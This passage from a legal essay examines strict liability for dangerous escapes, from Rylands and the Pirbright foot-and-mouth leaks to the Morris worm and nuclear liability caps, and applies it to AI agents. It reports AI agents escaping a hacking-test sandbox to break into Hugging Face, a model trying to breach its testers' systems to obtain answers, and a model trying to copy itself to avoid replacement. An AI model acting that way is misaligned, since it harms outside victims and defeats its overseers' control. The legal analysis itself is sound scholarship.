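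*Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) is much harsher. It argues that the opinion's prestige has discouraged courts from classifying activities as abnormally dangerous, even when businesses impose serious risks on outsiders.

### Testing an AI agent under the six factors

Suppose a developer wants to test how well an unreleased agent can break into computers. The developer turns off the safeguards that make the model refuse such tasks and gives the agent a practice network to attack. The test runs in a *sandbox*, a computing environment isolated from the internet except for one channel for fetching software. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of this kind and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a later section describes.

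**Likelihood of harm.** In the same month as the OpenAI case, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had tried to breach the institute's systems during a test, to find the answers to an impossible task. A court could not calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many tests passed without one. Cyanamid argued that huge quantities of acrylonitrile travelled safely every year, but this did not persuade the trial judge. A developer making a similar argument could expect the same response if its agents were plainly able to break out.

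Courts judge the gravity of harm by what could have happened as well as what did. Posner's model case for strict liability involved a balloonist who landed in a New York vegetable garden in 1822 but might have landed on the crowd. An agent that steals test answers does little damage, but it could use the same skills to shut down a hospital. This argument is limited because the *Restatement* counts only harm to people, land and belongings, and most computer break-ins cause none.

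The hardest factor for the victim is whether care can eliminate the risk. A developer can argue that the agent used a flaw in the sandbox that nobody knew about. The victim can answer that the developer could have run the test on machines with no outside connection. If that is right, the risk was avoidable, and under Posner's reasoning the victim has a good negligence claim and does not need strict liability. The factor supports strict liability only if useful tests require some connection, or if agents can defeat even the best isolation. The Washington court's approach to gas pipes would make strict liability even harder to establish, because the court asked only whether care could bring the risk below a high level.

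Whether an activity is a matter of common usage depends on how one describes it. Using AI agents is common, but few organisations turn off an unreleased model's safeguards to test its ability to attack computers. The trial judge in *Indiana Harbor* considered how many people take part in an activity, not how often it happens, and such tests are uncommon by that measure.

The first *Restatement* treated all aviation as ultrahazardous. As aircraft became safer, the Institute withdrew that view, but it kept strict liability for flights that are hazardous in themselves, such as tests of experimental aircraft. Courts could draw the same line between AI products in everyday use and tests of new models whose abilities nobody yet knows.

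**Place.** In 1969 Maryland's highest court held a filling station strictly liable for petrol that had leaked into a family's well. Filling stations were not especially dangerous, but a large tank next to a well was in the wrong place. For a computer test, network connections matter in the way that distance does for a tank. An isolated laboratory is a suitable place for a hacking agent, and a network with a route to the internet is a poor one. Sykes objects that a court able to judge a place inappropriate could equally find the choice of place negligent, and that criticism is fair here too.

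**Value to the community.** Developers test for dangerous abilities partly so they can add protections before release. A court might hesitate to make testing more expensive than releasing a model untested. But blasting is valuable too, and the Maine court saw no reason for the neighbours to bear its costs.

The third factor would probably decide the case. A court that believed isolation works would require the victim to prove negligence, but repeated escapes by well-isolated agents would give it good reason to impose strict liability. Posner's point about manufacturers would not protect the developer here, because the developer both made and ran the agent. It would be a much better defence for a developer whose model someone else had downloaded.

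### Whether courts will extend the doctrine to AI

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that the law should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that their safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Porcaro concludes that care cannot remove the risk. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means while the research keeps changing. Porcaro would let a victim recover the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or the user running it.

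The main example weakens the argument for strict liability. Porcaro stresses that OpenAI tested a powerful model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to learn that it was responsible for the break-in. Those facts suggest carelessness, which Posner would have said negligence law can handle. The argument is stronger when a developer does everything experts recommend and still loses control of an agent.

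Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies the six factors to a different kind of AI, a tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Researchers found in 2019 that it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected, because it predicted future spending instead of need. Changing what it predicted removed 84% of the measured bias. Henson argues that the remaining 16% is a risk that care cannot eliminate, and estimates that it could harm almost four million Black patients a year. But that estimate treats 16% of the original bias as if it were 16% of the patients. The 84% reduction from a single change also suggests that care is effective at reducing the risk.

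Henson's broader point is more persuasive. Like Huberman, Henson worries that developers often cannot foresee what their systems will do. Henson would therefore adapt the third factor for unpredictable systems and drop the factors about common usage and place. The *Restatement (Third)* would still be an obstacle, because it requires the risk to be foreseeable. But developers who have published warnings about their own models could hardly deny that the risk was foreseeable, even if the particular accident surprised them.

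The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. The *Restatement (Third)* imposes strict liability only for physical harm, which it defines as injury to the body or damage to land or tangible property. If an agent makes a pump at a waterworks burst, the victim has a claim. Wiping a company's files is a borderline case, and copying them does no physical harm, however much the company then spends on investigators and new passwords. Henson limits the proposal to injuries to people, land and personal property. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for physical danger, but thinks they could extend the doctrine, especially where an attack on computers causes physical damage. Porcaro thinks state legislatures could extend it too. The next section covers how courts have treated purely financial losses from viruses.

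Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in August 2026 that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Usefulness is the sixth factor in the older *Restatement* but is not a factor in the newer one, so his prediction is most likely to hold in states that still use the older test. Calo thinks negligence law can still push developers toward better testing, as it has in computer security. Victims would have to prove what went wrong inside systems they cannot inspect, but Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light. An agent's escape might support the same inference, though fault is less obvious when the agent escapes through a previously unknown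 flaw in its sandbox.

Hart reaches a similar conclusion about English law, imagining that OpenAI and Hugging Face were both English companies. An escaped agent that can conspire with others plainly fits Blackburn's phrase about mischief. But courts now treat *Rylands* as a branch of nuisance concerned with isolated escapes from land, which makes it hard to apply when the agent runs in a rented data centre and the victim's loss has nothing to do with land. Hart sees a case for a new form of strict liability, since the victim may not be able to find out what went wrong inside the model. He doubts that judges will create one, because most reported incidents could support a claim in negligence.

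Hart expects *trespass to goods*, the wrong of interfering with someone else's belongings, to fill some of the gaps. In 2026, an English court found Saudi Arabia liable for trespass by infecting a critic's phones with spyware. But the infection was deliberate, and Hart knows of no case about an unintended entry into someone's database.

On Hart's account, that could leave the first victim of a new kind of escape without a remedy. He accepts that OpenAI may not have been negligent if it could not reasonably have known about the flaw in its sandbox, just as Rylands did not know about the tunnels. The publicity makes later escapes easier to foresee, which helps later victims. Fletcher was a first victim too, and he won only because the Lords did not require him to prove that Rylands should have known.

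## Things that multiply after they escape

A virus or a breeding snake can multiply after it escapes, whereas the reservoir that flooded a mine in Rylands could release only the water it held. Most of the harm may come from descendants that the keeper never held, and trying to stop their spread may cost more than the damage they do directly. Computer programs that copy themselves raise the same problems.

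### The auctioneers and the virus

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads so easily among cattle, pigs and sheep that governments slaughter infected herds and stop farmers from moving healthy ones. A research institute at Pirbright in Surrey kept the virus for experiments. Around 1960, cattle nearby caught the disease, and the authorities closed the local markets. Weller & Co auctioned cattle at two of them, Guildford and Farnham, according to The Dairy Site's *FMD outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent* (2007). The firm sued the institute for its lost business.

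In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), auctioneers sued the institute over an escaped virus and lost. Mr Justice Widgery assumed that the institute had carelessly let the virus out. He observed that such an escape would foreseeably hurt almost every business in a farming area, including hauliers with no animals to carry and dairymen short of milk. He said the size of these losses was no reason to deny the auctioneers their rights. But according to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965), a duty of care required a risk of direct injury to the claimant's person or property, and the auctioneers owned no cattle that could fall ill. Their claim under *Rylands v Fletcher* failed too.

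### The leaking drains at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, scientists at Pirbright confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle from a nearby farm. The next day they identified the strain, and Pirbright was the only place in Britain known to hold it. Three organisations worked with it there: the Institute for Animal Health (a public research body), the vaccine maker Merial, and a small company called Stabilitech.

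The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) describes how the virus probably got out. Waste water containing live virus entered the site's drains and leaked into the soil through cracks in the pipes, gaps where tree roots had broken in, and unsealed manholes. Builders working close to the drains disturbed the soil, and their vehicles probably carried it away. Some of those vehicles drove past the first infected farm.

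*Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) reports that the government's inspector thought live virus was probably entering the drains but trusted a chemical treatment at the end of the system to kill it. The treatment was a temporary replacement for a heating plant that went out of service in 2003. Inspectors usually came once a year and tested none of the equipment. The maximum fine for breaching the licence was £5,000. Anderson blames the regulatory system as a whole rather than one overstretched official.

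The government lifted its restrictions on 8 September, and three days later a farmer reported another case. The virus changes slightly as it passes from farm to farm, so scientists could tell from its genetic sequence that at least one infected farm in the chain had not been detected. They found it within a week, but Anderson's review could not establish how the virus had travelled the 16 kilometres to get there. The outbreak infected eight farms and led to the slaughter of 2,160 animals.

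In November a faulty valve at Merial let the virus into the drains again. It went no further this time because the government had required the company to repair the drains before renewing its licence. Years of inspections without testing had not prevented the earlier escape.

### The farmers with healthy animals

Fourteen farmers sued the institute, Merial and the government department that had licensed them. Seven of them had lost animals in the slaughter. The institute and Merial paid these seven everything they claimed, without admitting liability, according to the High Court of Justice's *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* (2009), a later judgment about legal costs.

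A trial might have been difficult for the farmers. The organisations' strains were so alike that investigators could not tell whose virus had reached the farm, and each defendant believed that any liability lay with one of the others. The institute and Merial offered to pay jointly, so the farmers never had to prove which organisation was responsible. Victims could be much worse off if the possible defendants refused to cooperate.

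The other seven farmers had healthy animals that they could not move or export. Some missed sales, some paid for extra feed, and some had animals that grew too fat or too thin to fetch a good price. Mr Justice Tugendhat dismissed their claims without a trial. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), by the chambers that represented the institute, sets out his reasoning:

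1. An animal in worse condition might count as physical damage, but the farmers' other losses were purely economic, and the defendants owed no duty to prevent those.
2. Even the physical damage was too indirect. It came from the government's restrictions, and the virus never reached these farms. The restrictions covered all of Great Britain, so if these farmers could claim, hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers could too.
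3. The farmers could not avoid these limits by relying on nuisance or *Rylands* instead of negligence.

A commentator in FarmingUK's *United Kingdom-Landmark court decision* complained that the judge had put policy ahead of justice. Courts have good reason to fear liability to an unlimited number of people, but these losses were among the most predictable results of a leak, because a ban on moving livestock is the standard response to foot-and-mouth disease. A laboratory that pays only for slaughtered animals covers a small part of the harm it causes. In 2007 taxpayers covered some of the rest, partly through a £12.5 million support package for farmers in England.

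Australia's highest court was more generous to farmers in a similar position in *Perre v Apand Pty Ltd* (1999). A company had carelessly introduced bacterial wilt, a potato disease, onto a farm in South Australia. Western Australia banned potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of an outbreak, so neighbouring growers lost a valuable market although their own crops were healthy. The growers won because the company knew about the risk, they could do nothing to protect themselves, and the 20-kilometre rule limited how many people could claim, a boundary the British restrictions lacked.

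### Germany's law for engineered organisms

Germany's *Genetic Engineering Act* of 1990 deals with several of these problems. The operator of a laboratory or field trial is strictly liable if an organism's engineered properties kill or injure someone or damage property. Total liability for one event is currently capped at €85 million. The Act also provides for operators doing riskier work to arrange financial cover, such as insurance, but this duty has force only if the government issues a regulation setting out the details.

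The Act's presumption of causation applies only after a victim proves that the modified organism caused the damage. The law then presumes that the organism's engineered properties were responsible. The operator can rebut this by showing that another of the organism's properties was the probable cause. The victim can also demand information about the work from the operator, which helps when the evidence is inside a laboratory.

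KIT's *Haftungsregelungen*, a briefing from a German research institute, explains that strict liability applies to closed facilities, trial releases and products sold illegally. Once the authorities approve a product for sale, ordinary product liability applies instead, but the producer cannot avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale.

These rules would not have helped the farmers with healthy animals, because the Pirbright virus was not genetically modified and strict liability under the Act does not cover purely financial losses. But the Act has a separate rule for neighbouring farmers' claims for impaired use of land. Buchholz, in *On the Liability of Food Businesses for New Genetic Engineering*, distinguishes these claims from strict liability for engineered properties.

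If pollen from a modified crop prevents a neighbour from selling a harvest as organic, the grower may owe compensation for the lost income. If several growers could have been the source and nobody can tell which one was, each is responsible. Victims therefore have a right to compensation even when they can't trace the source, whereas the Surrey farmers obtained it only because two defendants agreed to pay jointly. The state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged these rules and other parts of the Act, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) upheld them.

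### Who owns an escaped sea lion

Wild animals can also multiply after an escape, and their former owners may no longer own them. In *Mullett v Bradley* (1898), a sea lion that its owner had brought east from the Pacific coast escaped into the Atlantic, and a fisherman caught it many miles away. A New York court held that the owner could not get it back because it had regained its natural liberty and showed no intention of returning, even though the Atlantic was not its native ocean.

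*Stephens v Albers* (1927) reached the opposite result. A silver fox escaped from a fur farm in Colorado, and a rancher shot it near his chickens. The fox had been born in captivity and had a tattoo in its ear. Albers, who knew the fur trade, bought the pelt, and the farm sued him. Colorado's Supreme Court held that the farm still owned the fox. The court wanted to protect an important local industry, and it reasoned that the tattoo gave a buyer good reason to suspect that the animal belonged to someone.

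In both cases the owner wanted the animal back, but an owner facing a claim for damage would rather have lost ownership of it. Under the Roman action for animals, liability ended with ownership, but under American law, losing ownership is not enough to end liability. The *Restatement (Second)* says that strict liability for a wild animal continues after an escape, but ends if an animal native to the area returns to its natural state there. A captive deer that rejoins the local deer adds little to the existing danger, while a sea lion in the Atlantic or a python in Florida increases it. The sea lion's owner could therefore have lost ownership of the animal and still been liable for injuries to anyone it bit.

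### Pythons without an owner

Continuing liability is useless when nobody knows who let the animal out. Burmese pythons come from Asia, and the population in Florida's Everglades probably began with a few pets that people released before 1985. The snakes have few natural enemies there, and raccoon and opossum numbers have fallen by about 99%. Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting* (2025), point out that the state has nobody to sue. Even if it found a former owner, that person could hardly pay for the damage, which may be impossible to undo.

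Florida now requires permits for many exotic animals and forbids releasing non-native species without one. In 2021 it added 16 kinds of reptile, including the Burmese python, to a list of high-risk species. Since 2017 it has also paid selected hunters an hourly wage to catch pythons, plus bonuses from $50 for a snake longer than four feet to $200 for an active nest, but the pythons are still spreading.

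Stone and Stone fear that robots could become a similar problem. A driverless taxi might keep earning fares and buying electricity after its owner had died or gone out of business. They propose several remedies for physical machines, mostly borrowed from the law of exotic animals. Some of these would work less well for software.

| Remedy in Stone and Stone | How it would work for a robot | Difficulty with a program that copies itself |
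|---|---|---|
| Licences | Inventors, manufacturers and owners of risky robots need permission | A copy made without permission has no licensed owner |
| Tagging and registration | An official who finds a stray robot can look up its owner | Copies share one tag, and someone may remove it |
| Ban on release | Abandoning a risky robot may be a crime | Prosecutors must find out who released the first copy |
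| Shut-off devices | The robot stops working once abandoned | One copy without a working switch can replace the rest |
| Compensation | The maker posts a bond or buys insurance | The bond may be far too small if the copies multiply |
| Bounties | Hunters earn a fee for each robot they catch or destroy | Deleting a copy achieves little while others keep multiplying |

Their most useful suggestion is to collect the money before anything escapes. Each robot's licence fee would go into an account, with larger fees for robots that would be harder to catch. An owner who disposed of the robot properly would get some or all of the money back. If the owner abandoned it, the money would go to whoever caught it. If Florida had taken such a deposit for every imported python, it could have paid for the hunt without finding the people who released the snakes, and owners would have had a reason to return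 the ones they didn't want.

They also propose a test for whether a robot has been abandoned. A regulator would ask its registered owner to give it an instruction, and if the robot did not obey in time, the law would treat it as out of control. This test is sensible for a taxi but insufficient for software, because one copy could obey while another runs somewhere else.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread by exploiting flaws in common programs, guessing passwords and using the trust between connected machines. Morris wanted to show how weak computer security was and did not intend to slow down anyone's computer.

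To limit the copying, Morris had the worm check whether each computer already held a copy. But a programmer could defend a computer by making it always report that it did, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself one time in seven even when a computer reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often the copies would run this check. Computers filled up with duplicates, and many slowed drastically or crashed. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late.

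Delay is especially harmful when the thing that escaped can multiply. If the number of infected computers doubles every hour from one, 1,024 are infected after ten hours and 4,096 after twelve, so three quarters of the infections occur in the last two hours. The keeper of an escaped tiger should also warn people quickly, but the tiger won't multiply in those hours. For software, the law should therefore penalise a late warning separately from the escape. If the developer would owe the same damages either way, it may prefer to keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the program.

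Nobody knows how much harm the worm did. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers came from a guess that about 60,000 were connected to the internet and that the worm had reached a tenth of them. In 1989 the US General Accounting Office reported cost estimates ranging from $100,000 to $10 million. A trade group for antivirus companies, which stood to benefit from a high estimate, put the cost at nearly $100 million. Almost all the cost was lost computer time and the work of cleaning up.

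Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby cause a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he also intended the loss. A federal appeal court disagreed in *United States v Morris* (1991). An earlier version of the law had repeated its mental-state requirement before the words about damage, but Congress removed the repetition in 1986. The court concluded that Congress wanted to punish people who break in on purpose, whether or not they mean to do harm.

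Congress has since divided the offence by state of mind, with heavier penalties for intentional damage, but someone who deliberately breaks into a computer can still be guilty of causing damage they never intended. This reasoning is hard to apply to a developer who never meant their agent to enter the computer it broke into (computer-crime claims over AI agents come up again in the Hugging Face case). The prosecution also did little for the victims. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, which went to the government.

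### Why software makers rarely pay

The worm's victims might also have blamed the suppliers of the programs it exploited. But software companies rarely pay damages for faulty code, mainly because their contracts limit their liability and tort law restricts claims for pure economic loss.

Under a typical licence, the supplier promises very little and limits any claim to the price of the software. In *Mortenson v Timberline* (2000), a bug that the supplier already knew about caused a building contractor's program to produce a bid $1.95 million too low. Washington's Supreme Court still enforced a licence term limiting the contractor's claim to what it had paid for the program. Customers can at least refuse such terms in principle, or buy insurance, and businesses with bargaining power sometimes negotiate better terms.

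A stranger who has not signed the licence still usually faces the second obstacle, the rule against recovering purely economic loss in negligence. After thieves stole card details from the American retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, credit unions that had to cancel and replace the affected cards sued BJ's for negligence. In 2009 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected the claim because the loss was purely economic, much like that of a farmer whose healthy sheep miss the market. The credit unions argued that the old plastic cards had become useless, but the court did not accept that as property damage.

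Some claims get past these barriers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and forced Delta Air Lines to cancel thousands of flights. Delta sued for about $500 million, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let its claims for gross negligence and computer trespass go ahead, finding that CrowdStrike might have breached duties that did not depend on the contract. Delta was a large customer with expensive lawyers, though, and a stranded passenger would have found it much harder to sue.

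There are good reasons to be lenient with software makers, but those reasons are weaker when a company releases something that can spread to people who never chose to use it. Every large program contains bugs, the supplier of a $50 program cannot know whether its customer runs a flower shop or an airport, and free software might disappear if volunteers had to pay for every failure.

### An AI agent on other people's machines

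A developer can stop an agent by cutting off its access to the model that directs it, as long as that model runs only on the developer's servers. The developer loses that power if the model runs elsewhere, which can happen when someone downloads or steals the weights or the agent copies them. Stone and Stone cite a report of a ChatGPT model that tried to copy itself to other servers when its replacement seemed imminent, though this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

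The victim first has to find a keeper. A developer could mark its model, as the fur farm marked its fox, but the mark would identify only the developer. Thousands of people may have downloaded the model, just as three organisations at Pirbright held nearly the same virus. Companies that rent out computers know who pays for each machine, so their records would often be more useful. If the agent is running on a hacked computer, however, there is no rental payment to trace, and only a deposit or an industry fund would guarantee the victim any money.

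A developer that had lost control of a copy might argue that it was no longer the keeper. A good answer is the American rule that losing an animal does not end liability for it. But the developer might invoke the exception for native animals, arguing that criminals already run plenty of hacking agents and one more makes no difference. A court should accept that argument only if the escaped model was no more capable than those already in circulation, which would seldom be true of a company's newest model.

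Proving what caused the harm may be harder for software than for a virus. The foot-and-mouth virus mutated as it spread, which let scientists reconstruct its route, but copies of an AI model can be identical. The activity logs investigators would need may also be held on machines belonging to many owners.

A legislature could adapt the German presumption. Once a victim proved that a copy of a particular model had done the damage, the law would presume that the model's own behaviour, not a user's instructions, was responsible. The developer could rebut this by showing that someone had probably told the agent to do it. This rule would be fair where the developer holds the test results and training records, but less fair where a stranger has retrained the model.

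The rule on financial loss would still exclude most of the damage. Suppose an escaped agent wipes the computers of ten companies, costing each $1 million. To stop it spreading, the government orders 1,000 other companies to disconnect their systems, at a cost of $100,000 each. The total loss is $110 million. If a court followed *Pride* and counted wiped computers as damaged property, only the first ten companies could recover, and the developer would owe $10 million. A $20 million safeguard that was certain to prevent the escape would be worth having, but the developer would save money by going without it.

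If everyone who lost money could claim, including the disconnected companies' customers and suppliers, the bill could bankrupt the developer before the first ten victims were paid. *Perre* suggests a workable compromise. A statute could allow claims, up to a fixed total, by any company officially ordered to disconnect, and require that the companies with damaged computers be paid first. The order would identify the claimants, as the 20-kilometre rule did for the potato growers. Companies further down the chain would have to rely on their own insurance.

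## Nuclear reactors and falling satellites

Governments decided in advance which losses from a nuclear accident the law would cover, when few power reactors existed, whereas the farmers around Pirbright learned which of their losses were covered only after the virus had escaped. Governments had little choice, because American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had no record of accidents to base prices on.

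### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what reactor owners could owe the public after an accident, and to ensure that money would be available up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the owner of each nuclear site must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The industry calls these payments retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident.

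The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, counts 95 reactors in the scheme. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, each owner also owes a surcharge of up to 5%.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Insurers of the site that had the accident | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
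| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors, $158 million each | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed sum | No fixed total |

If an accident does $5 billion of damage, the site's insurers pay the first $500 million and reactor owners split the remaining $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. The owner of a perfectly run reactor a thousand miles away owes the same share as the owner of the one that failed. Victims of a worse accident might have to wait, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, and the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years to arrive. The industry owes nothing above $16.3 billion. Congress has committed itself to considering further relief, but the Act does not specify where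 the money would come from.

After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, owners must also give up most of their legal defences. The NRC decided that even the accident at Three Mile Island did not meet this threshold.

Reactors below 100 megawatts are not part of the second layer. Under the rules in force in early 2025, a proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool would have carried at most $74 million of insurance, although its reactors together would have generated as much as a medium-sized conventional reactor. The federal government would have paid for damage above the insurance, up to a total of $560 million. Laws that identify dangerous AI models by the computing power used to train them could leave a similar gap for a developer who runs many smaller models together.

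### Making the operator pay for everyone

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 set minimum rules on nuclear liability for the countries that joined. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments linked the two treaties and later strengthened both, as the timeline in WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) shows.

Both treaties rely on *channelling*, which means placing all liability for an accident on one party, whoever else contributed. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, the reactor's operator pays and the valve's manufacturer owes the victims nothing. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official explanation of the treaty, gives two reasons for this. Without channelling, every supplier would need insurance against the same accident, and insurers can offer only limited cover. Victims would also have to wait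 while the companies argued in court over who was at fault. American law has much the same result, because victims can sue a supplier but the operator's cover pays.

Channelling liability to the operator weakens the valve maker's reason to be careful. Under the Paris Convention, the operator cannot recover compensation it has paid from a supplier unless their contract allows it. An operator who wants better valves therefore has to negotiate for them or inspect them.

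The Vienna Convention calls the operator's liability "absolute" (Centre for International Law, *1963 Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, 1963). The operator still has a few defences, including war, insurrection and, unless national law provides otherwise, an exceptional natural disaster. A court may also reduce the claim of a victim who was grossly negligent. Sabotage by a third party is not a defence, and the Nuclear Energy Agency confirms that terrorism is not a defence under the Paris Convention either.

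If nuclear material is stolen, lost or abandoned, the operator last responsible for it is still liable for the harm it causes. Under the Vienna Convention, victims can claim for up to 20 years after the theft or loss. By analogy, a developer would remain liable for what thieves did with a stolen model.

The revised Paris Convention also covers some financial losses, which the farmers with healthy animals could not recover. A fisherman who cannot sell contaminated fish can claim for lost income, even though nobody owns fish in the sea. A hotel beside a contaminated beach can claim too, but a shop that supplies the fisherman cannot. Nobody can claim if tourists stay away because of a rumour and no radiation escaped. The treaty also covers the cost of reasonable measures to prevent harm, such as evacuating a city, and the losses those measures cause. A similar rule for AI would probably compensate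 the thousand companies in the earlier example that the government ordered to disconnect.

The original Vienna Convention let governments cap an operator's liability at as little as $5 million. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*, the revised Paris rules raise the operator's minimum to €700 million, and public funds can bring the total to €1.5 billion. Operators must carry insurance or other financial security, and insurers took a long time to provide the cover. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021) reports that the British insurance pool increased its capacity from about €200 million in 2004 to €1.2 billion, in time for the new rules to take effect in January 2022.

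### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had $140 million of cover available, and they had begun helping people by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not spend, which some families did. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

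The last lawsuit over the Three Mile Island accident ended in 2003. According to the NRC, claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half the cover available in 1979. No American accident has ever exhausted the first layer of insurance, so nobody knows how well the retrospective premiums would work.

In 2011 a tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors released radiation. Japanese law made the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), liable without limit but required only ¥120 billion of cover, then worth about $1.5 billion. The law excused operators for exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government declined to apply that exception. It created a public body to fund compensation, and TEPCO and other nuclear operators were to repay the money over many years. In 2012 the state took control of TEPCO.

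The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that damages to the public from the Fukushima accident have exceeded $90 billion. It calculates that American owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident involving three reactors at one site. Japanese victims therefore did better under unlimited liability than they would have under the American cap, but only because the state kept TEPCO solvent.

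### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson say the cap spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents, and so subsidises nuclear power and puts other kinds of energy at a disadvantage. Supporters say it guarantees money that victims might never get from an ordinary lawsuit, or might get much later.

Which side is right depends largely on what the owner could have paid without the Act. If a reactor whose owner is worth $2 billion has an accident that causes $10 billion in damage, the victims could collect $2 billion plus any insurance in an ordinary lawsuit. Under the Act they can collect all $10 billion, because the owners of other reactors contribute. But if the accident causes $100 billion in damage and the owner is worth $50 billion, the Act limits the victims to $16.3 billion, and the owner's shareholders keep most of what they would otherwise have lost.

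The value of the subsidy also depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows. If a $100 billion accident happens once in 100,000 years of running a reactor, the $83.7 billion above the cap amounts to an expected loss of $837,000 a year for each reactor. That is about three-quarters of the $1.1 million average premium for $500 million of cover at a one-reactor site. If the accident happens once in 10,000 years, the expected loss is $8.4 million a year.

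*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that capping liability does not limit the harm an accident can do. The shared insurance can also exist without the cap. Some Paris Convention countries put no limit on what an operator owes but require only a fixed amount of cover. The American nuclear industry still considers the cap necessary for building new reactors. It may be right, but if it needs the public to bear its worst losses, it is receiving a subsidy, even if the public has good reasons to provide one.

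### Insurers as inspectors

The strongest claim for the nuclear system is that it made reactors safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds a surcharge for plants it rates as riskier. Its ratings agree fairly well with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

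Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while a 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000. In 1992, the NRC reviewed the accidents that had actually happened, and the insurers' figure proved much closer.

None of this proves that insurance caused the improvement. Serious incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The insurers' ratings might agree with the NRC's reports only because the insurers and the NRC noticed the same faults. Premiums are also small. A reactor can sell hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity in a year, so a surcharge on a $1.1 million premium is unlikely to change how a company runs it.

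Mutual liability gives owners a stronger reason to care about each other's safety. Each reactor's owner may owe $158 million for somebody else's accident, and another meltdown would damage the whole industry's reputation. After Three Mile Island the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and shares what it learns. Any utility that belongs to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's *mutual* (an insurer that its policyholders own), must join the institute. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

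Japan's experience is a reason not to rely on liability alone. Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that Japanese officials and companies overlooked uncomfortable knowledge about safety before the Fukushima accident, even though the plant's operator, TEPCO, faced unlimited liability.

### Satellites that fall on other countries

Space law also settles liability in advance, but places it on governments. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state is liable for damage caused by a space object if it launched the object, paid for the launch or provided the launch site, even if a private company owns the object. The Convention does not cap liability or require insurance. An injured person's government normally brings the claim through diplomatic channels. If the two sides cannot agree, a commission can decide the claim, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed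 to be bound.

The standard depends on where the damage happens. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, except to the extent that the claimant caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. For damage to another state's spacecraft in space, it is liable only if it was at fault. People on the ground have not chosen to take part in space travel and can do little to avoid falling debris, whereas satellite operators create similar risks for one another.

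Fault is hard to establish in orbit. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one above Siberia and destroyed it. The Russian satellite could not steer and the American one could, but no treaty rule determined which had to give way. Neither government made a claim under the Convention.

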